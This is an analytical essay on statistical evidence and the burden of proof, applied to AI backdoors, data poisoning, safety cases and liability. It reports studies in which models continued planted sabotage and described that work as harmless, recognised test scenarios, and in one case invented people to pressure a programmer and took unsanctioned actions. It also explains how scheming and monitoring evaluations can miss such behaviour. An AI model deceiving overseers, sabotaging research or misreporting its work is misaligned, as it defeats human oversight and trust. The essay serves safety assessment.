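Enoch and colleagues instead ask whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. Suppose you have a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Before you see the result, you don't know that you have lost. If you check the numbers in a newspaper, you can know it, even if the chance of a misprint leaves the same one-in-a-million chance that you won. If you had won, the newspaper would probably have printed your number, and you would not believe you had lost.

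If another company's bus had hit the car, the Blue Bus Company would still have run 80% of the blue buses, and a court relying on that figure would still have held the company liable. A reliable witness, however, would probably have testified differently.

This explains the intuition, but Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. If they were choosing a legal system for their children, they would pick one that convicts fewer innocent people over one that convicts only when the court knows the defendant is guilty.

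They give a practical reason for courts to be wary of bare statistics. If a court will convict John because 99% of the crowd didn't pay, it will convict him whether or not he buys a ticket, so he has no legal reason to buy one. Evidence that depends on what John does, such as a video of him climbing the fence, gives him a reason to obey the law.

Smith replies that statistical evidence can be sensitive and still be unfair to use. In his example, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and only one of them paid. The police catch Joe with a television and know nothing else about him. Suppose Joe stole it and would otherwise have gone home empty-handed. Then the evidence against him would not have existed if he had been innocent, but convicting him on it still seems wrong. The court also can't tell whether its evidence is sensitive without first deciding whether Joe is guilty.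 The argument from incentives doesn't fully explain this case either. Convicting everyone seen with a television would give Joe no reason to pay for one, but it would deter him from taking one.

### Would a mistake need explaining?

Smith proposes that a verdict needs normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, it would take more explanation for the claim to be false than for it to be true. If a witness identifies a Blue Bus Company bus and is wrong, there must be some explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a misleading logo. If the company runs 80% of the blue buses and a different company's bus hit the car, nothing needs explaining, because one blue bus in five belongs to someone else.

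A court can apply this test to the evidence without knowing whether the defendant is guilty. Smith would require it in addition to the usual probability thresholds, so it would never make a conviction easier.

In *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, Blome-Tillmann offers a counterexample to the test and concludes that normic support can't explain the reluctance to rely on bare statistics. Enoch and colleagues agree that mistakes based on statistics invite a "you win some, you lose some" attitude, but they ask why the law should favor mistakes that have explanations. An innocent person suffers as much from either kind. This objection is hard to answer, and Smith accepts that he has not shown why normic support should matter to the law.

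### Betting on guilt and believing in it

Buchak explains the paradox by separating belief from credence, which is a person's degree of confidence in a claim. Suppose someone steals your phone while only Jake and Barbara are in the room, and you know that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake did it should be 10/11, or about 91%, so if you had to bet, you should bet on Jake. But Buchak thinks you shouldn't believe he did it, and Jake could fairly object if you accused him. Suppose instead that men and women are equally likely to steal phones, but a witness who is right 90% of the time says she saw Jake take yours. You could believe he did it, although your credence would be slightly lower, at 90%.

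She suggests that belief depends on the causal connection Thomson describes, and that credence can't capture it. Jake would be a man whether or not he had stolen the phone.

Belief matters because blame depends on it. People blame someone in proportion to how bad the act was, not how likely the person is to have done it. If you are 99% sure that someone stole a candy bar, you blame them a little. If you think there is a 20% chance that someone robbed an orphan, you don't blame them one-fifth as much as you would if you were certain. Courts also don't scale sentences to the probability of guilt, giving two years for 90% and four years for 95%.

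Buchak thinks that blaming a person on statistics alone is always wrong, even if 99.9% of people like them are guilty. Similarly, Enoch and Spectre argue in *Statistical resentment* that knowing that 95% of your co-workers badmouth each other never makes it appropriate to resent a particular colleague. These arguments start from how people ordinarily blame one another, so they will not persuade someone who thinks the ordinary practice is a mistake.

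### The case for probability

Hedden and Colyvan (2019), in *Legal Probabilism*, defend the view that legal standards of proof are best understood as probabilities, which they argue is more flexible than its critics realize. Krauss (2022), in *Statistical Evidence*, goes further and argues that statistical evidence alone should be enough for a conviction or a finding of liability. This position is unpopular, and the philosopher Ross describes defending liability in the bus case as "heretical" in recent philosophy.

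The best argument for relying on bare statistics is accuracy. In 100 accidents like the blue bus case, a court that always rejected the claim would be wrong about 80 times, and one that always accepted it would be wrong about 20 times. Someone who prefers the first court has to justify its mistakes to about 60 more people. One answer is that the second court would make the Blue Bus Company pay for all 100 accidents and the other company for none, so the other company would have no financial reason to drive carefully. That is a serious problem, but its size depends on how many cases have no better evidence.

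DNA evidence makes it even harder to reject all statistical evidence. In a cold hit, the police search a database for a DNA profile from a crime scene and find a match with someone they had no other reason to suspect. Courts have convicted some defendants on little more than a cold hit, although other defendants have won acquittals or appeals.

A match can be much weaker evidence than it sounds. Thomson describes a killer with four unusual features that only one man in ten million shares. Among a billion men, 100 would have all four, so a man with those features and no other connection to the crime has only a 1% chance of being the killer. But if one person in a trillion shares a DNA profile, the expected number of other matches among eight billion people is 0.008, so the probability that the suspect is the source is about 99%, ignoring laboratory errors and close relatives. That is the same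 probability as for John the gatecrasher, but far fewer people would object to a conviction based on the DNA match.

Thomson can explain the difference. The culprit's presence caused the DNA to be there, and if only one person has the profile, the evidence points to that person. Enoch and colleagues can explain it too, because if the suspect had been innocent, the police would probably not have found his DNA. Smith has more trouble, because a coincidental match, however unlikely, needs no special explanation. He accepts that his test would block convictions based only on a cold hit, and leaves open whether this counts against the convictions or against the test. Di Bello's *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* argues that if DNA evidence fails the test, so does virtually every other kind of trial evidence. If that is right, the test is too strict to be useful in court.

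### Which claims about a model have this problem?

The engineers who found more security holes when a request mentioned the region have statistical evidence of a fault. Unlike the gatecrasher evidence, it comes from an experiment on the model itself. The evidence is sensitive to whether something is wrong, because the engineers would probably not have seen so large a gap if mentioning the region made no difference. It is also causally connected to the suspected fault, because an effect of mentioning the region would explain the gap.

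The gap is more like the gatecrasher evidence when someone uses it to explain a single program. Suppose that 80% of the insecure programs were extra, and that mentioning the region never prevents a hole. A customer with one of these programs could say that the region's name was 80% likely to be responsible for the hole. But if this particular hole were an ordinary bug, the trial would have come out the same way, and the hole would need no special explanation. The customer could appeal to Thomson's employer example, since a hidden association in the model could explain both the higher rate and this hole. But the association explains this hole only if the program is one of the extra ones, which is the point in dispute.

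The same problem arises with suppliers. Suppose a company bought 90% of its training documents from one supplier and 10% from another, and has good evidence that one document was poisoned but has lost that document. If every document was equally likely to be the poisoned one, the probability that it came from the larger supplier is 90%. As in the bus case, even an honest supplier would come under suspicion simply for selling more data. Accusing a state because most known campaigns of this kind came from there would have the same weakness as the case against Jake.

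The company could get better evidence by retraining the model without the larger supplier's data. If that removed the fault, and removing the same amount of other data did not, the result would connect the supplier's data to the fault, but it would not show that the supplier knew about the problem.

A recovered trigger connects a cause to the model's behavior even more directly, because the phrase would not work if the model had no conditional behavior. But evidence can be individualized for one claim and not for another. In Thomson's example, the driver saw that a taxi had caused her accident, which was individualized evidence that the vehicle was a taxi but not that it was red. Similarly, a working trigger is individualized evidence that the model has a conditional behavior, but not of who put it there, or even that anyone did so deliberately.

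A dataset's owner can plant a secret response in the data before publishing it. If a model later gives that response, this is the closest thing to a DNA match. Training on the dataset would explain the response, so it would be a mistake to reject this evidence just because it comes with a p-value. But like a suspect's DNA at a crime scene, it links the model to the dataset without showing how the connection came about.

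### Blaming a supplier and withholding a model

These objections are mostly to using bare statistics to hold someone responsible. Enoch and colleagues note that people can rationally avoid sandwiches from a deli with a bad record, and that using statistics to decide on some precautions raises no suspicion.

Buchak contrasts two people who could help others by using statistics about a group. A doctor must choose between two drugs, one of which works better for people with a certain harmless condition. Testing for the condition is painful and expensive, but the condition is much more common in the patient's group, so the doctor should take the group into account. A police officer knows that drivers from some group are more often impaired on a particular stretch of highway. Stopping more of them might prevent accidents, but Buchak thinks the officer shouldn't, because each stop implies a judgment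 about the driver.

Withholding a model is more like the doctor's choice, because the company is deciding what to expose its users to and doesn't have to believe that anyone did anything wrong. If the expected harm from using the model is great enough, the company can act on a probability well below what any court would need for a verdict. But accusing a developer of sabotage, a data supplier of poisoning, or a state of ordering either assigns blame. The company needs evidence about what the accused did before it does that, however high the probability from the statistics alone.

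Withdrawing a model also harms people. A clinic might rely on it to translate for patients, and a small developer might not survive losing its main customer. This harm should be weighed against the risk of keeping the model in use, as it was when regulators paused vaccines, and serious harm can be a good reason to wait for more evidence. Withdrawal still isn't a form of blame, but calling it "only a precaution" doesn't justify skipping that comparison.

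Withdrawing a model can also imply an accusation. Buchak describes a shopkeeper who keeps a close eye on a teenager because many teenagers shoplift. Watching her may protect the stock, but it also treats her as untrustworthy. A company that withheld every model made in one country because earlier models from there had backdoors would face the same objection. The company can avoid much of this objection by testing all suppliers' models in the same way and announcing only the test result.

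As in the argument about John's ticket, a supplier has no reason to clean up its data if its models stay banned whatever they contain. But if the company will test a repaired model and restore it when the fault is gone, the supplier has a reason to repair it, even if nobody finds out who caused the fault.

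## What does a safety case ask for instead of proof of a fault?

People who run aircraft, railways and nuclear plants often have to show that a system is safe enough before they put it into use, usually in a document called a safety case. If their evidence is too weak, the system stays out of use, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. By contrast, anyone who accuses a supplier of sabotage has to provide evidence of it, and the accusation fails if that evidence is too weak.

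In a safety case, the unexplained rise in insecure code from 10% to 14% leaves a gap in the company's argument for using the model, whereas in a dispute with the model's supplier it would leave a gap in the engineers' accusation. The company has to show that whatever caused the rise won't do too much harm, even if critics haven't proved that there is a backdoor.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope matters because a model may be safe enough for writing a web page but not for writing payment software.

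### A short case for a coding model

Suppose the company decides that, for any kind of request, at most 6 of every 1,000 programs the model writes may reach customers with a serious security hole. Its main claim is that the model has no hidden behavior that would break this limit. The company argues that such a behavior would have to get into the model during training, escape the tests, and then produce insecure code that gets past human reviewers. For each step, the table gives a claim, the evidence for it, and a defeater, which is a reason to doubt the claim or its evidence. The details are invented.

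| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Training: it is unlikely to have created a harmful hidden behavior | The supplier's records of its data sources | A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, and the records could miss them |
| Testing: a hidden behavior would probably have shown up | 2,000 tasks in varied wording, with no unexplained difference in security | The tests may not have included the trigger |
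| Review: the company would catch enough of the insecure code | Reviewers found 95% of the holes that engineers planted in a trial | The planted holes may have been easier to spot than real ones |

A company writing an honest safety case lists these doubts from the start and answers those it can. For example, it might ask outside specialists to plant holes that are harder to find, then test its reviewers again.

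The engineers' result damages the testing claim most, because the evidence for that claim was that the wording made no unexplained difference. The company can't repair the claim by writing "only one unexplained difference" instead, because the tests were meant to reveal hidden behavior and this difference may be a sign of it.

The training claim also becomes weaker, because something made the model respond to the region's name and nothing in the supplier's records indicated it. An unintended association can break the limit as easily as a planted one, so it doesn't help much that the cause is probably innocent web text.

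The evidence that reviewers catch 95% of insecure programs still holds, but they now have more to catch. If 10% of programs are insecure, 5 in every 1,000 programs are insecure and get past review, but at the 14% rate for requests that mention the region, the number rises to 7, which is over the limit. If 5% of requests mention the region, the average across all requests is 5.1, so a company that had set its limit for the average would meet it even though customers in that region received more insecure programs than the limit allows.

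Even 7 in 1,000 may be too low. If the region's name is only part of a stronger trigger, nearly every program might be insecure when the full trigger appears, and the reviewers would let through about 50 in 1,000. A safety case therefore needs either an explanation for the rise or a margin large enough to cover any cause. To stay within the limit whatever the cause, the company would need reviewers who catch 99.4% of insecure programs. Otherwise, it could use the model only for work where a security hole does little damage.

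The engineers should repeat the trial on new tasks before stopping a deployment, since not every oddity is a good enough reason to stop one. If the gap disappears, the company can restore the testing claim, but it should report both trials.

### How developers argue that a model isn't deceiving them

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues adapted safety cases to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). The simplest argument they describe is that a model can't cause a catastrophe because it lacks the ability. If the model has that ability, a developer might argue that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. Deception is the main threat to the argument from good behavior, since a model that was faking good behavior would pass many of the same tests as a well-behaved one.

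*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arguments a developer could make about a model that might secretly pursue its own goals. The developer could argue that the model is unable to scheme, that it could not do harm by scheming, or that control measures would prevent unacceptable outcomes even if it tried. Evidence that the model shares its developers' aims could support the case. An argument from inability doesn't depend on the model's good intentions, but it gets harder to make as models improve. It is hard to make for a model like Mythos 5, which invented several people to pressure a programmer.

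Developers began to publish documents of this kind in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, first argued that experience with earlier models and the incentives in training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals. It then claimed that Anthropic's alignment assessment had found no such goals. The report still argued partly from what the model was unable to do, but this now included undermining that assessment.

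Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, begins by claiming that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Most of the remaining case depends on this claim, because if a model can't plan in secret, finding no sign of a plan is good evidence that there isn't one. Anthropic then distinguishes misalignment that would appear across many kinds of input from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, as a backdoor does. It considers a severe, unknown problem of the widespread kind "very unlikely". For the context-dependent kind, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It separately claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would include poisoned data, is low.

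According to the commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert capabilities were false. A shared weakness like this can matter more than everything else in a safety case. Suppose a harmful behavior has to get past three safeguards, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that the model can act covertly and so get past all three. The chance that all three fail rises to about 2.1%, almost all of it from the possibility of covert action. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

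Some of Anthropic's own disclosures are defeaters for that claim. Mowshowitz points to the disclosure that some training exposed chain-of-thought reasoning to grading. This may teach a model to write reasoning that graders like, which would make an absence of suspicious thoughts less reassuring. He also objects that Anthropic noticed its models' attacks on real systems only after events at OpenAI prompted a review of old transcripts, which is a reason to doubt that it would notice something subtler.

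Anthropic's claims implied that the risk was very low, but it rated the risk as low, one step worse, because it had become less certain that its methods would find a fault. It did not need a new fault to justify the worse rating.

### What the outside reviewers accepted

METR has reviewed several of these documents, starting with the 2025 pilot. In March, it reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested may weaken the alignment assessment.

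In May, METR (2026) published a review of a different part of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger that a model could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". From the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation since the model's release supported it.

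METR was therefore judging both whether the model was safe enough and whether Anthropic had shown that it was. A regulator who cared only about the model's safety could have ignored the faulty survey. Under a safety-case rule, the operator has to repair the argument even when the reviewer thinks its conclusion is true, because the next model may be less safe, and a reviewer relying on the same weak argument would approve it too.

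The evidence can also be narrower than the claim it supports. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected a passage about its monitoring system. Its staff had tried to defeat only one key component of that system.

### No sabotage in 297 scenarios

Test results in a safety case often consist of zero failures, and there is a simple way to work out what that is worth. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is

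(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this equal to 0.05. Any higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model that passes 30 trials could still fail up to about 10% of the time, and one that passes 300 could fail up to about 1% of the time.

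In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, UK AISI placed four Claude models in simulated jobs at an AI company and asked them to carry out research tasks, such as adjusting the behavior of a future model. It found no spontaneous sabotage. There were 297 scenarios, but UK AISI's summary doesn't give the number of runs for each model. If every model went through every scenario once, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/297, or about 1%, on each model's rate of spontaneous sabotage.

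Pooling the four models would give 1,188 runs and a bound of about 0.25% on the failure rate, but only if all four have the same rate. The developer of one model can't use the good behavior of the other three as evidence about its own.

The 1% bound is optimistic. The scenarios combine a limited set of research aims and methods, so they resemble one another, and if they provide only as much information as 30 unrelated scenarios, the bound is about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the researchers would have recognized any sabotage. They used language models to grade the transcripts and people to check the results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) covers an earlier round with four other models, in which every flagged transcript that people reviewed was a false alarm. The researchers found it hard to tune the grader because they had no confirmed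 sabotage to tune it on. If the grading would catch only half of real cases, the 1% bound doubles to 2%.

### Untested triggers and recognized tests

The rule of three applies only to situations like the ones in the test. Suppose a model sabotages research only when a task mentions one particular project, and none of the 297 scenarios mentions it. The model will pass all of them, as a clean model would, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result is no evidence about that backdoor. Running the same scenarios another thousand times would not change this. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might wait until it was confident of escaping detection, or for "some other trigger".

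Test results for one kind of misbehavior also don't carry over to another. UK AISI's sabotage tests found no spontaneous sabotage by Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but a later Anthropic model, Mythos 5, took the unsanctioned actions that the company investigated.

If a model can recognize tests, fewer of the trials are useful. If it recognizes 90% of the scenarios and always behaves well in those, only about 30 of the 297 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test, and the bound rises to about 10%. If it recognizes all of them, the tests provide no bound on its behavior in real use. All four models could reliably tell UK AISI's scenarios from real use when asked to. This doesn't show that they did so during the tests, because the question itself may have made them look for clues.

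Souly and colleagues tried to find out how models recognize a test. In the simulated setting, they reran ordinary tasks from their own institute's use of a coding assistant. The models had trouble telling the simulation from real use, and the best was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But they could pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the tasks were so sensitive. The researchers argue that this is less of a problem than it seems, since a model given an equally sensitive task in real use might also suspect a test and behave the same way. That argument is reasonable as long as the real tasks look like the simulated ones. But a model with real access to a company's systems might find proof that it was not in a test, and the simulation results don't cover that case.

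UK AISI also gave each model a history in which an earlier agent had begun to sabotage the work, and checked whether the model continued the sabotage. Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.6 did in 3% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, and Mythos Preview in 7%. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, despite what it had written in its chain of thought. The other two models that continued did this in 5% to 8% of cases.

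These figures can serve as a defeater (a reason to doubt a safety case's argument), but not as an estimate of how often a model would commit sabotage, because it may never encounter such a history in real use. A company whose safety case depends on reviewers reading the model's own account of its work would have to explain why that account can be trusted, or have the reviewers check the work itself.

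### Failures too rare to test for

When the acceptable failure rate is low enough, even perfect tests cannot in practice run long enough to demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini examined this problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). The most critical systems on a passenger aircraft may have a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, an operator would need three billion hours without a failure to support that figure, which is more than 340,000 years on one machine.

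Starting from a prior belief about the failure rate doesn't help much unless the prior is already strong. For someone who begins with no idea of the rate, Littlewood and Strigini calculated what t hours without a failure are worth. Under the usual assumptions, the probability of surviving another s hours is

t/(t + s).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Its chance of running for the next million hours without failing is about one in 1,000.

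An AI company can run many copies of a model at once, so it can collect trials far faster than an aircraft maker. To support a limit of one serious failure in a million requests, it would need about three million independent trials with no serious failure. Computers could run that many trials, but somebody has to write enough different tasks and judge the results. If an automatic grader wrongly flagged one transcript in 1,000, people would have to read about 3,000 flagged transcripts and judge every one correctly.

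Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence, including good experience with similar systems, and concluded that none could justify such extreme figures. It is hard to know whether a new system is similar to earlier ones in the ways that matter. Anthropic bases part of its August case on experience with its earlier models, and it lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion doesn't refute Anthropic's, because "low" risk is a much more modest claim than one failure in a billion hours. But no developer could establish a figure like that for a language model by adding more tests of the present kind.

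### Do authors only look for good news?

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. The people who prepared the actual one had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. He warned against starting from the conclusion that an aircraft is safe and then collecting support for it.

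Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, extends the criticism to safety cases in general in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice and believe the evidence that it is. She would rather engineers looked for ways it could be unsafe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which reconsiders the foundations of AI safety cases, cites research on "probative blindness", where safety work makes people more confident though they learn little about the actual danger.

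The criticism applies well to AI developers, because the company that writes the safety case usually also wants to sell the model. Listing explicit defeaters is one reply, since authors must then write down how they could be wrong, but they still choose which doubts to list. Anthropic's August report covers eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, and Mowshowitz objects that answering eight threats the company had already prepared for is little evidence about a ninth. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is too dangerous. Its writer would have a reason to look for threats the developer missed.

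Independent review is another reply. It can catch an error that favors the developer, as it did when METR discovered the miscounted survey answer, but its value depends on what the reviewer does and can see. The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved the work without reading the main reports.

METR does read the reports, but developers have controlled much of what it sees and publishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the reviewers doubted the methodology but agreed that the risk is low. METR had much more access for its *Independent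 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgment of the removed evidence.

A developer could answer part of Leveson's criticism with an experiment. A separate team would plant hidden behaviors in some copies of the model, mix them with clean copies, and ask the people who write the safety case to say which are safe. The writers would fail this test if they approved every copy. The rule of three is too rough for small numbers, but the exact calculation behind it still works. If the writers caught all ten altered copies, they might still miss up to 26% of similar hidden behaviors, at 95% confidence. The experiment would not measure how well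 they catch kinds of behavior that the other team did not plant.

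## Who should bear the burden of proof?

An outside critic who finds a strange pattern in a model usually can't get the records that would explain it. If nobody produces those records, the burden of proof determines who loses the argument.

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for an issue to be considered. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and to lose if the evidence leaves them undecided. Each duty can fall on a different party. In an English assault trial, a defendant who claims self-defense needs some evidence of it, but the prosecution must then disprove self-defense beyond reasonable doubt. Similarly, a rule could make a developer hand over its training records without making it prove that its model has no backdoor.

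### Who should have to produce what?

Where the burden of proof falls commonly depends on who holds the evidence, who created the risk, which mistake would be worse, and who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this last party the "cheapest cost avoider".

Holding the evidence is a good reason for a party to bear the burden of production, but a weaker reason to bear the burden of persuasion, because a party can have every relevant record and still be unable to prove a negative. Since the burden of persuasion determines who loses when the evidence is balanced, it should depend more on which mistake is worse.

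Nearly every consideration favors making the developer show that its model is safe enough to use. The developer has the weights, the training data and the earlier versions, it chose to release the model, and it can fix a fault at the source. But if the developer is accused of sabotaging its own model, the accuser should have to prove it, because a wrong finding could ruin an innocent company. The developer should still produce its records.

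An outside auditor can seldom explain a pattern it finds in a model's behavior, so if it had to prove the cause before publishing, it could not report most of its findings. But only the auditor knows its prompts, its grading rules and how many comparisons it made, so it should disclose these, as CrowdStrike did with its list of contexts, or show them privately to the developer if publishing them would help attackers.

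A business customer knows what it asked the model to do and, unlike a developer that never sees the code, can review the code before using it. It is therefore reasonable for the customer to answer to its own users for what it ships. When the customer complains to the developer, it should only have to show a difference that persists on new tasks. The developer should then have to investigate.

Whoever accuses a data supplier of poisoning should bear the burden of persuasion, because the supplier can do little to prove its innocence. It can produce records of where it collected its data, but it can't prove that the data were clean or that nobody changed them after delivery. If poisoned documents were as rare as in Anthropic's study, someone reading at random would need to read about 1.9 million documents to have a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one, even if every poisoned document were easy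 to recognize.

### The Post Office and its computer

The British Post Office prosecuted many of the subpostmasters who ran its branches because its Horizon accounting system showed money missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the Law Gazette. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze) recounts that a High Court judge concluded in December 2019 that errors in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls.

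The prosecution always had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but courts also presumed that computers were working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, wrote that without contrary evidence, courts would presume that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time". IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) notes that the phrase included computers. A subpostmaster who blamed Horizon therefore had to produce evidence against it. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that such evidence is unlikely to be available to anyone without access to the system. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* adds that subpostmasters lacked expertise in computing and forensic accounting.

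Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once put this burden on whoever relied on computer evidence, requiring them to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed it in 1999. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) suggests that the Post Office cases might well have gone differently if Section 69 had still been in force.

Computers usually work, but that fact can mislead a court because prosecutors don't choose accounts at random. Suppose that in one year, software creates a false shortfall at 100 of 10,000 branches, and subpostmasters steal from another 50. The software is correct for 99% of branches. But the Post Office investigates the 150 branches with shortfalls, and two-thirds of those subpostmasters are innocent.

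DIGIT reports that the government has blamed the wrongful convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a new presumption could not prevent. This is partly right, since someone willing to hide a known bug might also lie about whether the computer worked. Still, without the existing presumption that computers work properly, the Post Office would have had to argue in each case that Horizon was reliable, rather than say nothing. The Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* covers the concern that proving every device worked could slow trials. That is a good reason not to demand proof when nobody disputes the evidence, but a weak one when a defendant says the computer is wrong.

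Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (January 2025). PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics, replied that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove reliability. In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed bringing back section 69 (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

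In March, they tried a milder amendment. It would have abolished the presumption but let courts accept computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. According to Hansard, Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew it after discussions with the minister. Another peer expected the minister to act through the rules of criminal procedure instead. Baroness Kidron had asked how people harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system, and Hansard records that she called the new plan a "quick fix" that did not quite address the presumption itself. The bill became law in May without the amendment, leaving the presumption in place.

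American rule-makers have considered putting the burden on whoever offers the evidence. A proposed federal rule, quoted in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) suggests that validation studies showing a low error rate could make up for the lack of an explanation for how a system works. According to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the committee reviewed the proposal again in May 2026.

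A court that presumed a backdoor scanner was working would repeat the mistake courts made in the Post Office Horizon cases. The accused supplier would need the scanner's code and the model's weights to challenge the result. Whoever relies on the scanner should have to provide its false positive rate, measured on clean models similar to the suspected model.

### Europe's new product liability rules

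The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), does more to help people who lack access. It counts software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

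A claimant with enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The claimant can also rely on several presumptions, which the manufacturer may rebut.

| What happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
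| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

Presuming a defect when a developer fails to disclose its records goes further than the evidence alone would justify. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is defective. Developers of defective models withhold their records 60% of the time, and other developers withhold theirs 20% of the time to protect trade secrets. Withholding therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability of a defect to only 43%. But without the presumption, a developer could do better by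 hiding damaging records than by disclosing them.

Suppose a photo-storage app contains code that the model in the puzzle wrote for the suspect region. An attacker uses a security hole in the code to destroy a family's pictures. The family can sue the app's maker by showing that the hole made the app unsafe and let the attacker in. They don't need to know why the model wrote the flawed code, and the Directive doesn't let the maker pay less because an attacker also contributed to the loss. The family can therefore be compensated long before anyone knows who was to blame, and the maker can try to recover money afterwards from any other companies that are liable.

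A claim against the model's developer would be harder. The family might first have to prove that the model, or the code it wrote, legally counts as a component of the app. The engineers' trial also suggests that the region's name added only 40 of the 140 insecure programs, or 29%, so it would be difficult to show that the name likely caused this hole. But if a court had already found the model defective because it wrote insecure code for the region, the court might presume the causal link, since a security hole is typical of that defect. The developer could then use the same 29% in its defense. The Directive gives no percentage for "likely", so national courts will have to decide how much weight to give such figures.

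A developer also escapes liability if it proves that existing scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test, but their proof covers only certain constructions, and the developer would have to show that this particular defect was undiscoverable. The defense also depends on what people learned while the developer still controlled the product, so a better scanner invented during that time could defeat it.

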